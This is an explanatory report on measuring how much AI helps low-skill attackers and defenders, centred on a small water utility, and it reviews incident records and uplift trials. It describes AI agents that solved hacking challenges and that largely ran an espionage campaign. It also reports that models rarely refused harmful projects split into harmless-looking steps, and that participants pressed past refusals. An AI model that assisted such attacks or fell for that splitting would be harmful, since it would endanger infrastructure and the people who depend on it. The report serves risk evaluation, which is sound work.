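# Measuring AI uplift for low-skill attackers against low-skill defenders

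## What uplift means when neither side is expert

AI uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with AI and what a similar person achieves with their usual resources but without AI. In cybersecurity, the term is mostly applied to attackers, because AI developers and governments want to know whether a model could turn an amateur into a capable intruder. But defenders can use the same models, and many of them are also amateurs.

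An imaginary rural water utility serves a few thousand households. An operations clerk with no security training looks after its computers about one afternoon a week and calls the equipment vendor when something breaks. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, counts rural water utilities among the most vulnerable operators of critical infrastructure in the United States. The attacker has a grudge and a laptop but has never written an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Until recently, such a person depended on other people's tools. Professionals call these attackers "script kiddies". According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the number of potential attackers grew as those tools spread, and AI is now making it grow much faster.

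Suppose the attacker and the clerk both now have AI. The attacker uses an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers questions) to look for a way in. The clerk asks a chatbot which machines need updating and whether a strange login alert matters. The utility may be safer or in more danger than before either of them had AI, and we can't tell which from this example alone.

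The clerk is a low-skill defender, someone who is responsible for an organisation's systems, often as a small part of another job, and has no specialist security training. The grudge-holder is a low-skill attacker, someone who has no professional training in offensive security and relies on ready-made tools or AI. Either can be called a novice. The utility is a small operator, an organisation that runs systems others depend on but has few or no security staff. Clinics and schools are often small operators too.

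### The baseline

Uplift is the difference between what people can do with AI and what they could do without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the money, skill, tools and access the actor brings, and AI adds rungs to it. A novice starts with a shorter ladder than an expert, so the same model can help the novice reach the gate while making no difference to the expert, who could already reach it.

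Some AI developers define the baseline in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that counts "material uplift" only if it goes beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. The grudge-holder's baseline is therefore a search engine, hacking forums and downloadable tools, while the clerk's is the vendor's helpline and whatever outside help exists. Geller's 26 states matter because a clerk who can already get free security help has less to gain from a chatbot than one who cannot.

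Organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, an American research organisation, applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI institute ties it to bad actors doing real harm, and that OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. The word also suggests that AI helps the user. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift study" a misnomer because people in some of these studies did no better with AI. In this report, uplift can be zero or negative.

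Some researchers report uplift as a proportion instead of a difference. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, express the growth in expected harm relative to a baseline with little or no use of AI. The choice can change how large a result seems. If an attack's chance of success rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, the change can be reported as a tripling or as an increase of two percentage points. The definitions below use differences because they are easier to add and subtract across attackers and defenders.

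### How researchers measure it

A randomised trial is the standard way to isolate the effect of AI. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. If people chose for themselves whether to use AI, those who did might already be keener or more skilled, and researchers would mistake that advantage for an effect of AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) split 157 participants this way in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

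The task is often a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which participants break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Scoring is easy because a participant either has the text or does not. The usual version has no opponent, but in one variant teams attack each other while defending identical systems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used this variant to compare AI agents in both roles. It found no significant advantage for attack when a defence counted as successful only if it patched the system and kept it online. That condition would matter a good deal to a water utility, because switching off the pumps would keep intruders out but also stop the water supply.

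A cyber range is larger. It is a simulated network, cut off from real systems, on which attacks and defences can be tested. One example is "The Last Ones", which imitates an attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that the attacker must complete to take sensitive data from a protected database. Such a series, from first contact to final goal, is called an attack chain. Unlike a test with a single hidden text, a range can give partial credit for progress along the chain.

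### Grading the attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft, introduced the scale that many later studies use to describe attackers. It has five operational capacity levels. Each covers operations up to roughly the strength shown here:

| Level | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
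| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
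| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

The scale grades operations rather than people, so OC1 is an imperfect stand-in for "novice". RAND puts experienced hackers in OC1 when their attacks are completely untargeted. The level also includes people with some professional expertise at its upper end, so someone who has never written an exploit belongs near the bottom. Researchers who recruit "OC1 attackers" could end up with only security hobbyists and learn little about the novice with a grudge.

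RAND concedes that a single scale simplifies several things. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes separating them into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang objects that misuse testers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated. The objection applies even more to the defender, whom many tests omit.

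### The four pairings

A pairing is a combination of attacker skill and defender skill. Two skill levels on each side give four pairings, and AI could have a different effect in each.

| Attacker | Defender | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Novice | Does AI make small operators more or less exposed to amateurs? |
| Novice | Expert | Can AI carry an amateur past a professional security team? |
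| Expert | Novice | Can AI help an untrained administrator hold off professionals? |
| Expert | Expert | Which side gains when both already know what they are doing? |

Real incidents are easy to assign to the wrong pairing of attacker and defender skill. In July 2026 attackers hit water systems in at least 12 American states, and the US government tentatively attributed the attacks to Iran, according to News From The States' *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for New Hampshire's water suppliers* (2026). If the attribution holds, this was probably an expert attacker against mostly novice defenders. The attacks are good evidence that somebody wants to attack water utilities, but very weak evidence about what amateurs can do to them.

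### The notation

The probability that an attack succeeds within one attacker-defender pairing is p(a,d), where a is 1 if the attacker has AI and 0 if not, and d works the same way for the defender. So p(1,0) is the attacker's chance of success when only the attacker has AI.

- **Attacker uplift** is p(1,0) − p(0,0): how far AI raises the attacker's chances against a defender who has none.
- **Defender uplift** is p(0,0) − p(0,1): how far the defender's AI lowers the chances of an attacker who has none. The subtraction runs the other way round so that a positive number means the defender benefited.
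- **Net uplift** is p(1,1) − p(0,0): the change in attack success when both have AI, compared with neither having it. A positive number is bad news for the utility.
- **The interaction** is [p(1,1) − p(0,1)] − [p(1,0) − p(0,0)]: the attacker's gain from AI against a defender who has it, minus the attacker's gain against a defender who does not.

A little algebra ties them together:

net uplift = attacker uplift − defender uplift + interaction

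Some invented numbers show how much the interaction term can matter. Suppose the grudge-holder succeeds 20 percent of the time when neither side has AI, 50 percent when only the attacker has it, and 10 percent when only the clerk has it. Attacker uplift is then 30 points and defender uplift is 10. Subtracting one from the other gives a net uplift of 20 points, which is correct only if the interaction is zero.

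| p(1,1) | Interaction | Net uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 points | +20 points |
| 15% | −25 points | −5 points |
| 55% | +15 points | +35 points |

The 15 percent case could arise if both AIs affect the same weakness. For example, the attacker's agent might be good at finding machines that nobody has updated, while the clerk's chatbot helps get them updated. The attacker then loses most of the gain from AI, and the utility ends up slightly safer than before. The 55 percent case could arise if the clerk's chatbot helps against crude attacks but gives false reassurance during more polished ones. The clerk relaxes, and the assisted attacker does better than against a clerk with no AI. Either case is plausible when the defender cannot check the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise holds that AI may tip the balance between attack and defence in either direction.

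p is only the chance that an attempt works. Murray and colleagues distinguish this from "volume uplift", the number of attacks someone can launch, and "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims. An attacker who can try forty utilities in a weekend instead of one does more damage at the same p, so total harm could rise even if net uplift were zero.

### Why testing attackers alone is not enough

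A trial that gives AI to some attackers and not to others can estimate p(1,0) and p(0,0). Net uplift also depends on p(1,1), which the trial does not measure. In the invented example above, p(0,0) is 20 percent and p(1,0) is 50 percent, but p(1,1) could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so net uplift could be anywhere from −20 to +80 points. A separate trial that gives AI to some defenders facing unaided attackers would add an estimate of p(0,1), but not of p(1,1). Researchers can estimate net uplift directly by running some contests in which both sides have AI and others in which neither does. To estimate the interaction as well, they need all four combinations.

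*Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as the agent contest above, uses that four-way layout, with strategic guidance given to the attacking agent, the defending agent, both or neither. The experiment involved only AI models, so its results describe the value of extra guidance to software and cannot supply p(a,d) for a clerk and a grudge-holder. The layout would carry over well enough to an experiment with people.

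Another problem with attacker-only tests is that the usual capture-the-flag challenge has no defender, not even one without AI. An unaided clerk might still notice that a machine is running slowly and unplug it. The success rate in such a test therefore equals p(1,0) only if the clerk would have done nothing useful. That may be close to true for a utility where somebody checks the computers once a week, but researchers would have to show it.

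Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues want tests with active defenders because AI agents so easily solved the challenges in their *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). An active defender is a person or system that watches the network during an attack and can respond to it. They point out that offence-only tests omit the "counterbalancing uplift" to defenders, and that results from tests with defenders would depend on how skilled those defenders are. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) takes a step towards this by running AI attackers on the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. Developers also have a practical reason to want a measure of defenders' uplift, because the Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), expects them to weigh the benefits to defenders when they assess a model's cyber risks.

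### Why results from well-defended companies do not transfer

Even when a test includes a defender, its results describe only that defender. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating any single study as information about one configuration of people, task, setting and AI system. RAND's estimates show how much the setting can matter. Its experts gave an OC1 operation a 40 to 60 percent chance of success when exploiting software that the victim had failed to update, and at most 20 percent when it had to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security measures, scored the most capable attacker within each level, and counted any step that helped towards stealing an AI model. There is no reason to expect the same percentages if the victim is a rural utility and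 the attacker's goal is to stop the pumps.

Small operators are easier targets, but AI uplift against them is not necessarily larger. Against a company with a professional security team, a novice might succeed 1 percent of the time without AI and 2 percent with it, because the added capability is still rarely enough to get in. Against a utility that has left a control panel open to the internet with its factory password, the same novice might go from 90 percent to 92, because the attack already works without AI. Uplift can be large against targets in between, which a novice with ready-made tools usually fails to breach but a novice with AI often can. A trial run on a corporate network cannot show how many small operators fall in that middle range.

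Defender uplift may not transfer either. A professional has a fair chance of spotting a chatbot's wrong answer, and has monitoring tools and colleagues to check it against. The clerk has one afternoon a week for the work and can only call the vendor for help. But the clerk may also have left undone many simple tasks that a chatbot could quickly explain and that a professional would have finished years ago. A study of security professionals could therefore overstate or understate how much AI helps the clerk.

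## Establishing which low-skill attacks small operators face

Attackers with little skill break into the equipment that runs water, food and energy sites, and they have sometimes caused physical damage. AI's role in these attacks is much less clear. There is no mention of AI in the best evidence of amateurs reaching industrial equipment, and the best-documented amateur who used AI was breaking into firewalls around the world.

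### Recorded cases

*Unsophisticated Cyber Actor(s) Targeting Operational Technology* (2025), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is a short alert about intruders in the oil and gas sector. CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), written with the FBI and agencies in several other countries, covers hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes one intruder's five weeks of AI-assisted break-ins. The last row below is an espionage campaign, included for contrast because the attacker was clearly not a novice. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe it in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, using records at the AI developer Anthropic.

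| Attacker | Target | AI's recorded contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated intruders, 2025 | Control systems in American oil and gas | None | Risk of disruption and, in severe cases, physical damage |
| Pro-Russia hacktivists, 2023–2025 | Control panels at water, food and energy sites | None | Altered settings, loss of remote monitoring, some physical damage |
| Intruder seeking money, low-to-medium skill, early 2026 | More than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries | Plans, software, commands and reports | Stolen password databases at several organisations, repeated failures elsewhere |
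| Espionage group, 2025 | Governments and critical infrastructure in several countries | Carried out much of the operation | Theft of internal records |

The hacktivists broke in through remote-access connections exposed to the internet, typically with default, weak or missing passwords. They picked whichever victims they could reach and researched the company only after breaking in. They often misunderstood the equipment and could not predict what changing a setting would do. An earlier CISA fact sheet, *Defending OT Operations Against Ongoing Pro-Russia Hacktivist Activity*, had described the effects as mostly a nuisance, but by December 2025 CISA and its partners had seen these groups deliberately cause real harm.

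One of the groups, Sector16, is about the clearest example of a novice in the public evidence, and CISA calls it one. It formed in January 2025, claimed an intrusion jointly with a more established group, and later claimed others alone. Its members probably learned from other people. A novice's usual resources can therefore include a willing teacher, so a trial that allows its control group only a search engine could overstate how much AI helps novices.

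These amateurs got into the weakest systems with no recorded help from AI. AI could matter more by supplying the engineering knowledge they lacked once inside, or by letting them try more targets.

In Amazon's case, a Russian-speaking individual or small group mostly tried more places. The intruder got in through login pages that were open to the internet, using commonly reused passwords where there was no second login check. No flaw in the firewalls themselves was used. AI services from at least two companies helped the intruder produce so much custom software that AWS would normally have attributed it to a well-resourced development team.

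The intruder gave up on better-defended networks. AWS found notes that recorded repeated failures against updated systems and described one victim's key systems as "well-protected". When a network did not match the AI's plan, the intruder could not improvise and moved on to easier targets. AI seems to have provided what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift, as the intruder compromised more than 600 devices in 39 days. AWS believes that a campaign of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but nobody can observe the same intruder working without AI. Some victims were not small, since clusters of devices pointed to large organisations or to companies that manage other firms' networks.

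None of these cases combines an untrained attacker, documented help from AI and a small operator's control equipment. A scenario with all three is an inference, but a modest one, because the hacktivists and Amazon's intruder relied on nearly the same weaknesses.

Amateurs are not the main threat to infrastructure either. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on British critical infrastructure to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*.

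### The British warnings

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers used software built for authorised security testing, which lets AI agents run an attack. They paired it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people do, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

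The NCSC added that the agents' tools offered nothing beyond the reach of a typical attacker. Software that gives such an attacker nothing new could still greatly help a novice who could never have used the underlying tools by hand. The NCSC's finding does not show whether this is happening, because it does not separate attackers by skill. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these frameworks.

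The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. This helps the clerk's water utility much less than it helps an organisation where somebody is monitoring for attacks.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks could partly reflect existing attackers switching tools. Three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Horne expected that rise within months. The NCSC had been forecasting more frequent and more intense intrusions since at least May 2025, when its analysts judged that AI would "almost certainly" keep making parts of an intrusion more efficient.

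Two of the agency's judgements about 2028 bear on small operators:

- It is "highly likely" that attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. Ransomware locks up a victim's data or systems until the victim pays.
- Attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

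The forecast about old technology is more useful here than the ransomware forecast, which a single attack by a professional gang on a large hospital would fulfil. The old-technology forecast concerns many victims at once and a weakness that small operators often have. Outsiders cannot fully check either forecast because, as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) explains, the agency's assessments combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources.

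The NCSC also expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they own their systems and can change them. But David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, thinks attackers will gain more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature. The clerk can make little use of the structural advantage, because the utility owns the control panel but may have to call the vendor to change anything on it.

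### Does skill predict risk?

An AI company can see what victims cannot, namely what attackers ask its models to do. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave the account a risk score out of 100. The score is the sum of three parts:

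- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers the actor's intent, technical sophistication and efforts to avoid detection, along with any outside intelligence about them.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm and which interface the actor used.
- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers actual or potential consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition to account for cases such as an inexperienced user who plays with an AI coding agent and accidentally produces a working attack that can spread by itself. Multiplication would register no risk because intent is zero, even though the model gave substantial help towards an attack, while addition still gives the case a score above zero. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict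 whether an attack would succeed.

Technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques an account used was no better a predictor. The median account used 16, which Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years earlier.

The strongest marker of risk was using AI to move between machines inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that did so had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The espionage group scored the maximum of 100, though it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built a system in which an AI agent carried out successive stages of the attack while people made the main decisions.

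The share of accounts at medium risk or above also rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skill actors using AI during live operations, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

These findings are a good reason not to assume that low-skill attackers are low-risk, but they are weaker evidence that skill no longer matters. Anthropic's own model, Claude, graded sophistication from prompts and tool use, so it might have rated an expert who typed lazy requests as a beginner. The researchers also included only accounts with enough detail to map, which may have excluded many of the least competent users.

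Guru and colleagues point out that removing sophistication from the score barely changes the ranking of accounts, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But sophistication is one of several ingredients in a 35-point component, so removing it was unlikely to change the ranking much. The scores also have no baseline without AI, so they do not measure uplift.

These results fit better with a distinction made in an essay on Schneier on Security between skill, which a person has to learn, and ability, which a tool can supply. The essay says that AI widens the gap between the two, but that AI systems still do better when skilled people use them. A study can therefore still recruit attackers by skill, provided it also records how much of the attack the AI can carry out by itself.

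### What incident data miss

Official statistics can easily miss attacks on small victims. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). An attack that causes a pump fault affecting a few thousand households is unlikely to be among the 80. It may not be among the 1,831 either, because a clerk who finds that a controller has restarted may call the vendor without suspecting an intruder. The review's finding that 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways covers only large organisations.

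Surnow's *Who Pays?* argues that small firms may suffer the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks, because they can't afford good security and may not get access to the best defensive models. That may well be right, but the argument is based on firms' resources rather than a count of victims. Counting hacktivists' posts would overstate the number of attacks, because hacktivists regularly exaggerate minor intrusions or claim ones that never happened.

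The attacker's skill is often uncertain as well. CISA and its partners believe that Russian military intelligence probably helped create one of the hacktivist groups, and members of Sector16 may have had indirect support from the Russian government. An attacker who uses crude methods may therefore still have outside help or money.

AI makes skill even harder to judge, since it lets one person produce as much software as a team. AWS could judge its intruder's skill only because the intruder had left plans and notes on a publicly accessible server. More careful attackers don't do that, so the AI-assisted intruders that investigators know about are probably less careful than the rest.

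The same party rarely has evidence of both AI use and harm, because the victim sees the break-in and the AI provider sees the prompts. If the attacker runs an open model on a private computer, no provider sees the prompts. The fact that the hacktivist advisory doesn't mention AI is therefore weak evidence that nobody used it.

Incident data also leave out most failures. AWS reports how many devices the intruder compromised but not how many the intruder tried to compromise. Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts, so records like these can't provide any of the probabilities in the net uplift formula.

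### Writing the scenario

Researchers can still use incident records to choose which attack to simulate. To write a scenario, they decide on five elements and note which parts come from recorded cases and which they have assumed. A small water utility is a sensible first choice because water is among the hacktivists' recorded targets, and WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2025) relayed the government warning to the sector within two days. SaferAI's published risk scenarios can suggest other candidates.

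| Element | What to settle | Entry for the water utility | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, budget, motive and AI access | One person with no security training, $1,000 and an AI agent, who wants attention online | Motive from the hacktivists, AI use from AWS, budget from RAND's OC1 |
| Target | Equipment, customers and staff | Pumps serving a few thousand households, with a clerk who looks after the computers one afternoon a week | Sector recorded, staffing assumed |
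| Route | One way in, described in general terms | A remote-access login that is open to the internet and has a weak password | Recorded by CISA and AWS |
| Goal | A result that an observer can check | The clerk can no longer monitor the pumps remotely, so somebody has to go and run them by hand | Recorded by CISA |
| Time available | Hours for both sides | Five days for the attacker, with the clerk's afternoon falling on one of them | Assumed |

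Unlike the grudge-holder in the earlier example, who wants to hurt one particular utility, the hacktivists and Amazon's intruder took whatever was easy. The scenario should therefore offer several similar utilities and let the attacker give up on one and try another. A trial with only one target would measure persistence, which Amazon's intruder did not show.

The password should be weak but not the factory default, so that AI can make a difference. Loss of remote monitoring is a less dramatic goal than contaminated water, but attackers of this kind have achieved it. The time entry has to cover both the attacker and the defender because a two-day attack could end before the clerk next looks at a screen, and the trial would then not measure the effect of the clerk's AI.

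Someone who runs a small utility should read the draft before anyone builds the test network. That person will know whether the pumps can run by hand for a week, and so whether an attacker who reached the goal would harm anybody.

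## What trials of AI-assisted novice attackers have found

No published trial seems to have tested novices against anything like the water utility in the scenario. The closest studies had people attack systems set up for the test, with and without AI. Novices who used a chatbot made small or uncertain gains. In June 2026, RAND published a retest in which an AI agent, with almost no human help, solved challenges that nearly everyone in RAND's earlier trial had failed to solve.

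### Novices with chatbots

Meta, which develops the Llama models, ran an early study of this kind, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The company gave 62 volunteers from its staff two hacking challenges of similar difficulty, with an hour for each. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. They all attempted the first challenge with search engines but no AI, and the second with a chatbot running Llama 3 405B.

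The novices completed 22 percent more phases of the attack with AI and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with AI. Neither result was statistically significant, so the differences could easily be due to chance. No novice finished a whole challenge.

The study's main weakness is that participants always worked without AI in the first hour and with it in the second. They could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which would make AI look more useful than it was. But by the second hour some may have been rushing to get to a meeting, which would make AI look less useful. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable than Llama 3.

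RAND's trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, was larger and avoided the problem of order. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned it to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues gave AI to half of their 157 participants and none to the control group. They compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

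Participants worked on three attack chains covering network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They had eight hours for the harder material. The AI models, which were among the best available in mid-2025, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' rate by 5. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

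The trial had too few people in each group to reliably distinguish an 18-point gain from chance, so it doesn't show that AI had no effect. A gain that large would matter a great deal if it were real. The comparison between the 18-point and 5-point estimates is even less certain, because the 13-point difference includes the random error of both.

The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Outside a laboratory, encouragement from a chatbot might add little for an attacker who already has a grudge against the water utility, but it might keep someone who is merely curious from giving up in the first hour. RAND advises security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

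Safeguards, which make a model refuse or block harmful requests, also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40 percent of those people, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The same models might have helped novices more without safeguards.

An attacker may not meet the same resistance. A post on Schneier on Security predicts that people will share open models that lack such guardrails and can run on their own computers, much as script kiddies share hacking tools. Commercial safeguards also have gaps. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested ten models from four families and found that they rarely refused when a harmful project was split into harmless-looking steps, even though the same models recognised safety concerns when asked about them separately.

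Che and colleagues also designed eight tasks that an opportunistic amateur might realistically try, and had 38 novices make 101 attempts at them. Some attempts used code written by AI models from mid-2025, while others used only the internet. Participants with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

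A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small study, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59 percent chance that a randomly chosen participant with AI code would outperform one without it (confidence interval 46 to 72 percent), where 50 percent would mean no difference. Eight tasks are too few to settle the question. Completing more steps also isn't the same as a successful attack, since a novice who completes four steps of a five-step chain instead of three still hasn't stopped the pumps.

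### RAND's retest with an agent

RAND published its trial on May 28, 2026, and less than a month later published a follow-up that made the result outdated. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20, about 2 percent of the budget RAND allows an amateur at OC1.

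The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. They helped mainly by stepping in when a process froze.

Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of uplift. Almost nobody in the control group finished the harder chains, and the agent finished all of them, so the implied uplift for a novice on those challenges is close to 100 percentage points. This assumes that a novice could install the agent, give it the task and deal with a frozen process as RAND's researchers did. The assumption is untested because no novices took part in the retest, but it is not demanding. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people would still find the installation daunting, but note that a chatbot can help with it.

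They also saw one model use progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Anyone who runs such tests should watch for this, because a target still altered by an earlier attack is easier to break into than a fresh one. It also matters to the clerk, because if the vendor removes an intruder from the utility's systems but misses a few of the intruder's changes, the next attacker's agent may find and use them.

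### Why the first result is out of date

In the trial, a novice with a chatbot had to understand its advice, type the right commands, make sense of the error messages and ask for more advice. A mistake at any step could end the attack. An agent does all of this itself, so the novice's lack of skill matters much less.

The models had also improved. The research firm Lyptus measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. It found that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. In February 2026, the UK institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, using a stricter standard of 80 percent reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability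 is speeding past earlier projections*. At either rate, the length roughly triples in eight months, about the gap between the models in RAND's trial and those in its retest.

RAND changed both the model and the way it was used, so we can't tell from the retest how much each contributed. An older experiment suggests that making a model into an agent is not enough. Wan and colleagues, who also tested people, let Llama 3 run its own commands against a vulnerable machine in 85 test runs. It was good at identifying what was on the network, but every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. Their set-up was simple, so the model might have got further with a better one.

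There is also evidence that people can hold a good model back. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the 2025 models as agents on RAND's challenges and giving novices the 2026 models as chatbots.

For the water utility, the result matters more than whether the better model or the agent caused it, because an attacker can now use both. RAND's trial remains good evidence about novices with 2025 chatbots, but it no longer describes what novices can do. Most of the novices in the trial could not carry out the attack, and an agent now does that for them.

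The control group's results should stay valid much longer, because people without AI have not become better at hacking since January. Researchers could reuse those results as a baseline for the same challenges.

### What a person adds to an agent

A more realistic task suggests that the person still matters, although RAND's retest could give the opposite impression. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which is hacking that organisations commission to find their own weaknesses. The researchers sorted them into 20 pairs with similar experience and randomly assigned one person in each pair to use Claude Code, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other to work without AI.

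Participants had eight hours to attack the same simulated organisation, with an internet-facing network and three internal networks behind it. They started with one address and a list of permitted targets. Unlike in a capture-the-flag challenge, they had to decide what was worth pursuing. Experts then checked each reported weakness and scored it by severity.

| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone, one run |
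|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached an internal network | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings, but the best individual score came from someone working without AI. The AI cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5 percent of what the researchers paid each of them.

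The agent alone scored higher than people with AI did on average, but it never got beyond the outer network. It kept working on one application that led nowhere. One participant who was stuck on the same application told the agent to try a different one and got inside. Another asked the agent to keep looking after it concluded that it had no options left, and it found a way in. A third participant accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

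Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that a person and an AI together can go further than either alone. That is plausible, but the agent ran only once. Seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach an internal network, so an agent as good as those pairs would fail about one time in three. The choice of model matters too. The researchers chose theirs partly because it rarely refused security work, and a stronger model might have needed less help.

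The study included no novices, which is its main weakness as evidence about them. Its least experienced participants had already worked on practical penetration-testing projects. Persistence may not require much expertise, because anyone can tell an agent to try again, but choosing which of several leads to pursue next probably does. One participant noticed from experience that an attack was taking too long and asked the agent to find out why, but a novice would be less likely to notice the delay.

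Of the 13 people who reached an internal network with AI, 12 first got in through the same application. If many amateurs use the same few models, they may also tend to use the same routes. A small operator could then stop a large share of them by closing one common route, but might face many intrusions if it left that route open.

### Does AI help the least skilled most?

Many people think AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers by supplying knowledge that only the strong ones already have. The largest body of data on this question comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs a hacking practice platform and sells training on it. The company also hosted the challenges in Meta's study.

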